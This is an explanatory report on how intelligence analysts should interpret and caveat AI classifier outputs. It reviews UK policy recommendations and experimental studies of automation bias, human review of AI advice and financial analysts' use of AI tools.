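Suppose an election is three weeks away, and a classifier gives a 90% probability that a foreign state is running a network of social media accounts. An analyst who copied this estimate into her report would write "highly likely".

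She first needs to know what the 90% means. Suppose that the developers tested the classifier on a collection of networks, half of which were state-run, and that nine out of ten networks with this score turned out to be state-run. In that collection the odds started out even, so the score multiplied them by nine. But of the networks that the classifier examines in practice, only about 5% are state-run, which is odds of 1 to 19. The analyst should therefore calculate:

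1/19 × 9 = 9/19, or a 32% chance

The classifier's score is the same as before, but the right term is now "unlikely".

An agent who has no access to the classifier's data then reports that the foreign state has hired a company to run accounts like these. The analyst judges that she would be four times as likely to receive this report if the network were state-run:

1/19 × 9 × 4 = 36/19, or a 65% chance

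She can now write "likely". To decide how confident she is, she asks how much the answer depends on things she doesn't know well. If the true base rate is 2% instead of 5%, the chance is 42%, and if it is 15%, the chance is 86%. Those two figures and her original estimate fall under three different terms on the Yardstick. The agent is also new, and the developers tested the classifier on campaigns in other languages. She should probably give the judgment low confidence.

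She might write: "A foreign state is likely running this network. We have low confidence in this judgment because the software has not been tested on campaigns in this language and the human source is new." A technical annex could give the score and the test results.

The example contains three different quantities:

| Quantity | In the example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated probability | 90% | New data about the accounts, or a software update |
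| The analyst's probability | 65%, "likely" | A different base rate, or evidence from another source |
| The analyst's confidence | Low | Better tests of the model, or a longer record for the agent |

The classifier's score, the analyst's probability and her confidence can each change without the others. If engineers tested the classifier on hundreds of networks in the right language and got the same results as before, the analyst's probability would stay at 65%, but she might raise her confidence to moderate. If the agent turned out to have invented his report, she would lower her estimate back to "unlikely", but the classifier's score would still be 90%.

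Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information into one rating of "statistical confidence". The analyst would use measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data to rate the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine the two ratings. The result would help her choose both the probability term and the statement of analytical confidence.

A single rating could hide an important difference, though busy readers do need something simple. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time in tests closely relevant to the current forecast, and another was right 95% of the time in a country with different politics. Both might receive a middling rating. The first model's forecast should change the analyst's probability a little, and she can be fairly sure by how much, while the second's might justify a large change or hardly any. She would do better to base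 her probability on the known error rate, and her confidence on how sure she is that the rate applies.

### What the study recommended

The recommendations cover the whole path from the model to the minister:

- **Terminology.** PHIA should write guidance with standard terms for the limitations of AI, and set a threshold for telling decision-makers that analysts used it.
- **Caveats.** The main text should make sense to someone with no technical knowledge, with further details available on request.
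- **Training.** Analysts should learn to question AI outputs, and decision-makers and their staff should receive basic briefings on AI. Experts should also offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that rely on it.
- **Assurance.** The government should create an accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis. Each organisation would then test whether a system suited a particular problem, using a process that had itself been accredited.

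The threshold would separate minor uses of AI from those that readers need to know about. A warning could distract the reader if software only found a document that an analyst then read, but one is needed if the judgment would not hold were the model wrong. Participants generally thought the final report need only say that AI had been used, since the analyst was responsible for allowing for its errors. This is convenient for ministers, but it relies heavily on the analyst's ability to evaluate the model.

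Accreditation would help, but it requires good tests. Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, tried measuring analysts' speed, accuracy and heart rates as they worked with AI, but found these experiments less helpful than it had hoped. The Joint Intelligence Organisation is also too small to do much testing itself. It had 116 staff in March 2024, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), and in the previous year it produced 47 assessments for the Joint Intelligence Committee as well as many shorter products.

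### What has happened since

It is unclear how many of the recommendations the government had adopted by late 2026. According to Government Transformation's *AI pivotal for national security decisions*, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider the findings" when the study came out, but his party lost power three months later. The guide to uncertainty that PHIA published in March 2025 does not mention AI, so it contains neither the standard terms nor the disclosure threshold. PHIA may have issued other guidance inside government.

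Training may still be inadequate. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) wrote in June that many analysts did not understand AI tools well enough to judge what the tools were doing and which tasks they suited. This is one academic's assessment, based on published literature rather than a survey of British analysts. He argues that analysts need to be able to ask what question a tool can be used to answer, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents, but don't need to learn to build the tools.

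British oversight bodies have paid more attention to whether AI invades privacy than to whether its warnings are right. In 2024 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of surveillance powers, set out a framework for which AI systems fall within its remit. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* says that this framework now informs IPCO's inspections. In 2025 IPCO's panel of technical advisers published another framework, for judging whether an AI model is proportionate, though IPCO (2025) notes that it does not replace the legal test. Inspectors could correctly find that an agency had used a model lawfully and proportionately even if most of the model's warnings were wrong.

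Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could examine the reliability of AI-based assessments, but it reported that problems with its remit, resources and governance had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. In the second half of 2025, its website listed two current inquiries, one about cloud technologies and the other about a leak of data on Afghan applicants for resettlement. The prime minister received the cloud report in January 2026. Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, told Parliament that the report and the government's response are secret. The public therefore cannot read any discussion of AI they might contain.

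### Do caveats work under pressure?

Better caveats will not help if officials ignore them in a crisis. The officials in the exercise asked for more information about the model's limits, which is somewhat reassuring, but they were taking part in a study of AI and no election was really at risk. In the Iran war, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated target intelligence for expediency.

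Readers may not understand a technical caveat even without a crisis. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with statistics and graphs during the Covid-19 pandemic. One of their interviewees thought a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill or interpretation from its reader. Optional briefings might not solve this problem, because the officials who most need them could skip them.

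The best protection is to account for the model's weaknesses in the judgment itself. If the analyst writes "the model gives 90%" and adds a paragraph about base rates, a hurried minister will remember the 90%. If she factors in the base rates herself and writes "unlikely", a minister who skips the paragraph will still have roughly the right idea. This works less well for conveying confidence, because "likely" looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak. It would help to add what could change the judgment, for example that the network would again seem unlikely to be state-run if the agent proved unreliable.

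### Warnings that only a machine could find

More seriously, the officials' demand for corroboration from non-AI sources may lead them to ignore warnings based on patterns that only AI can find. Finding such patterns is one reason to use AI.

Ellison distinguishes AI tools that do work people could in principle do themselves, such as sorting a million messages by topic, from tools that find patterns analysts might never have found on their own. For the first kind of output, a person can check a sample, and it is reasonable to ask for a human-readable source. The second kind may have no such source, even when the warning is true.

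The absence of corroboration means very little when a campaign is so well hidden that human sources would rarely notice it. Suppose the classifier has flagged the network, and the analyst puts the chance that it is state-run at 32%. Human sources would notice a state-run campaign 5% of the time, and would wrongly report one 1% of the time when there was none. If they report nothing, the chance falls from 32% to about 31%, which is too small a change to justify an official dismissing the warning because nobody else had seen the campaign.

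The amount of corroboration required should therefore depend on what the official wants to do. Asking a social media company to look at some accounts is a small step, and a 32% chance may easily justify it. Publicly accusing a foreign government three weeks before an election calls for more corroboration, because a mistake would be hard to undo. The officials in the exercise were already thinking this way when they accepted AI as a reason to investigate. However, some threats allow no small first step, or leave no time for a second one. Hughes and colleagues also note that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time the AI had saved.

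It also seems wrong to insist that corroboration come from a non-AI source. A different AI system working from satellite images may be more independent of the classifier than a human analyst who has read the classifier's output. A long record of accurate warnings does not corroborate a particular warning, but it can justify acting on one. Officials still have good reason to want a source they can interpret, because they can question it, but they should not confuse understanding a source with having independent evidence.

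### How far the findings still apply

The researchers finished collecting evidence in January 2024, and some of their results depend on the attitudes and technology of that time. AI has improved enormously since then. The officials who doubted that AI could explain causes were reacting to an imaginary classifier, so their doubts are weak evidence about current language models, some of which forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. Officials' technical knowledge may also have changed, since many of them have probably used a chatbot by now.

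Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became more familiar. That would be good if officials had seen the systems perform well on similar problems. But familiarity can also make people less careful, and Ellison warns that people comfortable with digital technology may trust AI's outputs more.

The officials' preference for interpretable sources may be the study's most outdated finding. In 2024 an official could easily tell a classifier's score from a report written by an analyst. A current model can supply the score, a clear explanation and a list of alternatives, all in the usual format. This could satisfy an official who wanted an interpretable source, even though the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. The officials in the exercise also knew which intelligence came from AI, so their caution is weak evidence of how they would have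 treated the report on the Chinese ship.

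## Experiments on whether people check what a machine tells them

The officials in the British exercise distrusted an imaginary classifier, but the exercise had no correct answer, so nobody could tell whether their distrust was justified. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting a task with a known answer, deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

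*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The researchers drew the public group from a 2022 survey in nine countries, selecting people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy by checking three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Five practice rounds gave immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, with a limit of ten or seven seconds each. The first five were easier, and a careful person could always work out the answer. The harder pictures could hide one of the features completely.

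After answering, participants received advice from a supposed teammate in about eight of every nine rounds, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. The main results are from the easier rounds with AI advice.

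| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. The last row is the most useful comparison because it leaves out the rounds where the AI was right. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it.

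The gap between the groups is probably real, and the percentages may understate it. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. If first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, cadets abandoned a right answer after wrong advice roughly 11% of the time, and the public roughly 35%.

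The public's errors are weaker evidence of bias. Guessing between two answers is right about half the time, and many of these people could barely do better. Someone who is guessing has no contrary evidence to ignore, and would be sensible to follow an algorithm that had passed extensive tests. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The finding about correct advice is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues say they limited this analysis to advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them. The AI was right in about half, or 258. If cadets wrongly rejected its advice in 229 of those, they rejected good advice almost 90% of the time, which is hard to believe.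 More likely, most of them had already given the same answer as the AI.

The figures therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. They also cannot show whether the cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

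Aversion to automation can be as deadly as bias toward it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *Vincennes*, whose combat system, by their account, had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' behaviour was sensible, but the label was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random and the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and an analyst reading a vendor's description of its product may be in the same position.

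### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets knew much more about it than the public did. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the original public survey.

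But the groups differed in other ways. All the cadets were at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were 72% male and the public sample 43%. The cadets also answered three years later, when far more people had used AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and those who did may have tried harder at a task that resembles their future work. The biggest problem for the training explanation is that, after the researchers accounted for which group people belonged to, those with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice.

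The survey that supplied the public sample had suggested that people's background in AI mattered. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compared the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

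The evidence for this theory is weaker than the sample size suggests. The curve shows how often people switched their answers, whether or not the advice was right, so a high point doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. Very few people scored near the top of the index, which makes the estimate there less certain. AI background and the other measured traits were also poor predictors of who would switch. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. When they changed their answers, those with little AI background were right only about half the time, while those with a lot were right nearly 70% of the time. The later study did not reproduce the curve, but it tested only for a straight-line relationship, which could miss a curved one.

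Skill also affected how often people switched answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. This is reasonable, since people who are bad at a task have more to gain from advice.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for military personnel on this task, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. Their later work with the cadets showed a large difference. If West Point cadets differ this much from other educated people of the same age, experienced intelligence analysts could differ from both, in either direction.

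### When a reviewer makes things worse

An agency that adds a human reviewer wants the final answers to be more accurate than the machine's, but in experiments they often aren't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

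The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). An agency could therefore truthfully report that AI had improved its analysts' accuracy even if the AI alone would have been more accurate.

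The result depended heavily on who was better at the start. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
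|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These experiments suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

A short example shows how a diligent reviewer can do harm. Suppose that software sorts 1,000 reports into threats and non-threats and gets 900 right. A reviewer reads them all and corrects 40 of the 100 errors. She also overrules 72 of the 900 correct answers, which is only 8% of them. The number of errors is now

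100 − 40 + 72 = 132

and accuracy has fallen from 90% to 86.8%. She may well feel that she has been useful, because she can point to 40 real mistakes that she caught.

More generally, let *a* be the software's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *h* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *h* × *a*

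or, equivalently, if *c*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The better the software, the more selective she has to be.

| Software's accuracy | How many times likelier she must be to overrule a wrong answer than a right one |
|---:|---:|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

To reduce the total number of errors, she needed to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, but in the example she was only five times as likely. She might do better by overruling the software only when she had evidence it lacked. If she then corrected 20 errors and spoiled 5 right answers, she would catch half as many errors as before, but the total would fall to 85.

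Counting errors can also be misleading, because a missed attack is usually much worse than a false alarm. In 10,000 district-days, the hypothetical system that flags districts for insurgent attacks raises 160 correct flags and 490 false ones, and misses 40 attacks. If a reviewer cancels 60% of the false flags and 25% of the correct ones, the errors fall from 530 to 276, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 25% to 38%. But she has also cancelled warnings of 40 real attacks, so the number that arrive without warning doubles to 80. Whether her work is worthwhile depends on what the commander would have done with the flags, which accuracy scores don't measure.

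### How far the pooled results apply now

The AI systems in the pooled experiments are old, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, there are now more tasks where giving a person the final say lowers accuracy. Some agencies that promise to keep a person in charge of every important judgment may have good reasons for it, such as accountability, but they shouldn't assume that it makes their judgments more accurate.

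However, the pattern is an average over very different experiments, and an intelligence analyst may have an advantage that most participants lacked. In a typical experiment, the person and the AI see the same material. An analyst may have read a secret report that the software never received, or may know that a sensor was broken. She could then be right to overrule the software in that case, even if it generally forecasts better than she does.

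The type of task also mattered. When choosing between fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When creating something, such as a text or an image, they did somewhat better together than either did alone (*g* = 0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant. Since drafting an assessment is partly a creative task and deciding whether to issue a warning is a choice between options, an agency could find that AI improved its reports but made its decisions about warnings slightly worse.

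Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the work in advance, so that the person and the software each do only the parts they are better at. Only three of the experiments had tried this, and their results were promising but inconclusive. For a forecast, the software might estimate the probability while a person checks whether the data are genuine and current, because bad data caused some of the worst model forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

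### Finding information and weighing it

Two more recent studies used tasks closer to an analyst's work than identifying birds. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave German soldiers 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles. Most of the soldiers came from a master's course in intelligence. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only briefly, and the rest were distractions that did not cover it. Fourteen soldiers used a tool with AI search, automatic summaries and labels for names and places, while fifteen had only keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph.

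The researchers marked the answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took nearly four hours on average. The soldiers with AI scored higher overall. They did clearly better on factual questions, such as how many people the gas had injured, but not on questions that required them to weigh conflicting arguments. Their estimates of probability were also closer to the experts', perhaps because they had got through more of the articles. They were no more confident in their judgments than the other group.

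The experiment was small and compared the soldiers with experts rather than with established facts. It also did not test whether the soldiers would notice the tool's mistakes, although some did. Three participants had planned to use the labels to find relevant articles but gave up after seeing errors such as people marked as places. Those errors were easy to spot, but it would be much harder to notice that a summary had left out the one sentence contradicting the rest of an article, especially in half an hour.

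Finding more information can also make judgments worse. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studied financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. In December 2023 the data company FactSet gave its subscribers Mercury, an AI tool that could answer questions from FactSet's databases and produce charts. The researchers examined 46,853 report-firm pairs from January 2022 to October 2024, each covering one company in an analyst's report. They compared changes in reports that cited FactSet with changes in reports that did not.

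After Mercury was introduced, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other forecasts. The decline occurred mainly among analysts who covered more complex sets of companies, worked in smaller teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no decline.

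The AI's information seems to have been good enough, but the analysts had trouble processing it. To test the information's quality, the researchers trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the same reports' contents, together with company accounts and recent forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall, even where the busy analysts' did. The newer reports also contained more conflicting good and bad news about the same company, which takes longer to reconcile.

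Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet, but not which analysts had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so some later reports may have come from a different sort of analyst. The researchers tried to correct for this in several ways, and found no similar change in reports citing three rival data services. Their explanation is therefore fairly convincing, though a randomised experiment would give stronger evidence.

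The result probably carries over to intelligence in one respect, because intelligence analysts also work to deadlines with more material than they can read, and their sources conflict more often than company accounts do. Financial analysts, however, learn within months whether each forecast was right. If they still did worse with more information, intelligence analysts could easily do worse too without finding out, because they may wait years for an answer or never get one.

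But the study does not show how much an intelligence agency's accuracy would change, or even that it would fall. Agencies put a draft through several reviewers, who might catch what an overloaded author had missed. Most agencies, however, could not fall back on a statistical model, because it would need thousands of past cases with known outcomes, which exist for company earnings but not for invasions. Newer AI might help reconcile the evidence as well as gather it. Xue and colleagues recommend tools that rank conflicting signals, together with lighter workloads and stronger review when the AI finds contradictions. For an agency, this means analysts should use the time AI saves on searching to weigh what it finds. If managers assign more reports instead, accuracy may well suffer.

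### Remedies for too much trust

A common suggestion is that analysts record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Everyone in both aircraft experiments did this, and no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments do not show whether it helps. The participants were also cadets and members of the public rather than analysts. If recording a judgment first does help, people who see the software's answer first, as most analysts probably do, will make more errors than the cadets did.

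Recording an analyst's first judgment also has a benefit that doesn't depend on changing anyone's behaviour. Once the outcome is known, the agency can count how many of the software's errors she corrected and how many of its right answers she changed to wrong ones. It needs both numbers to decide whether her review is worthwhile. But the method takes time and doesn't suit every use of AI. An analyst can't independently judge two million detections, or form her own view of a ranked list without reading everything on it.

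Software can easily be made to show its uncertainty, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments whose participants included doctors, students and online workers, and found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to performance. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review from an American national laboratory, describes more encouraging results. In one experiment, people without expertise slowed down and relied less on the software when it communicated its uncertainty properly. In another, a medical tool pointed out cases on which experts would probably disagree and gave arguments for each side, and the experts then reviewed more of the contentious cases.

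One experiment in that review did test intelligence analysts. Dhami and colleagues (2025) compared words for probability with pictures of it. The analysts responded slightly more to differences in the words than in the pictures, but their interpretations were inconsistent in every format. The experiment tested how analysts understand uncertainty, not whether they catch a machine's mistakes. It still matters for warning, because a display can't prevent excessive trust if two analysts read it differently. When Dreslin and Baweja published in July 2025, they planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories about uncertainty in AI output but had not begun.

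Explanations are another popular idea, but the pooled experiments found no significant benefit from them. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, reports better results from experiments at the US National Intelligence University. Participants counted things in pictures or documents, such as four-door cars in a photograph, because Hood wanted tasks that resembled intelligence analysts' work. Some saw only the AI's preferred answer, while others saw the output of six models, with statistics showing which fitted best.

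Experienced professionals were more accurate when they received the fuller output, and also when they could choose between the two formats, whichever they chose. People who saw more detail thought they had relied on the AI more, but they had not. Perhaps the detail, or having a choice, made them look harder at the picture. That would be a good result, but it would mean that the explanation worked by getting people to do the task themselves. The statistics showed which model fitted its data best, not where the cars were, so they could hardly have helped people check the answer directly.

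In another of Hood's experiments, members of the public played film executives and decided which films to make. The experiment led some of them to think of themselves as non-experts, and these people accepted the AI's advice more often if its format had changed since practice, for instance from "likely" to "75-percent probability". An agency that redesigns a screen could therefore change how much its newer staff trust the software, even if the software is no better than before.

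Tests of such features should include cases where the software is wrong, because more trust is an improvement only when the software is reliable. Some designers judge the features by whether they increase trust. According to a study quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), trust in military AI varies with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceive and the information the interface shows.

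Of these remedies, training has the weakest experimental support relative to how often people recommend it. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit, but West Point did not randomly assign anyone to its courses for the experiment. An intelligence school could run a better test fairly cheaply by teaching a random half of a class about AI's weaknesses and then giving everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The test would need right advice as well as wrong, because if it contained only errors, a course that taught people to distrust everything would look like a success.

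Planting known errors measures whether people are checking, and may also keep them alert. In the aircraft experiments, researchers planted wrong advice and counted who followed it. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

An intelligence agency that tested its reviewers this way would need to plant many errors. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. But if she reviews 20 items a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, she would need two years of working days to see 100 of them. Planting more would speed up the test, but it might also make her more watchful than in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Combining the results of ten reviewers would shorten the test to about ten weeks, but it would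 measure the team and not any one member. The agency should also count how many sound items each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in the aircraft experiments could check the advice only by looking at the same picture again. They could not telephone a radar station or ask for another photograph, so the experiments can't show how often people would seek other evidence if they could. But the officers who dismissed NORAD's false alarms and the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship succeeded by consulting such evidence.

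Participants also saw far more errors than an analyst would. The aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time. An analyst who reads 20 outputs a day from software that is right 99% of the time will see about one error a week, after a long run of good answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8% error rate could therefore underestimate the rate among people who use a good system every day.

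Threats are also rare, and the most dangerous mistake may be to assume there is no threat because the machine has not flagged one. The aircraft experiments covered only cases in which people followed wrong advice. They could not test whether people fail to act because the software has raised no alarm, since participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. In the district example, an analyst who looks only at flagged districts will not catch the 40 attacks that the system misses, however carefully she checks.

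Analysts face a different kind of time pressure from the participants. Ten seconds per aircraft is a severe limit, but participants had nothing else to do, and the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. An analyst may have all afternoon for one report and still not check it properly because six others are due. The study of financial analysts captures this pressure much better because it measured real workloads. The stakes in the survey were also tiny, since cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing it, whether or not their answers were right. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or frighten them into deferring to the machine.

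Participants answered alone, and nobody outranked them. In an agency, an analyst may privately disbelieve a machine's warning and pass it on anyway, as KGB officers in London did with reports they thought were wrong. Such an analyst would count as a success in an experiment on individual judgment. Kahn and colleagues note that orders to trust an algorithm more than is warranted could cause errors even if no operator was biased, and suggest testing this with teams.

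Participants in laboratory experiments can all see the evidence, but an analyst may be unable to check a forecast because she lacks the clearance to read the report behind it. She also has to consider whether someone is deceiving her, whereas the people identifying aircraft could assume the pictures were genuine. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* points out that analysts must judge how intelligence was produced as well as whether it is accurate.

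Intelligence agencies may have run better experiments, testing their own analysts with classified material and the tools they actually use. They would have good reason not to publish the results, because an adversary could learn from them which false reports those analysts tend to believe.
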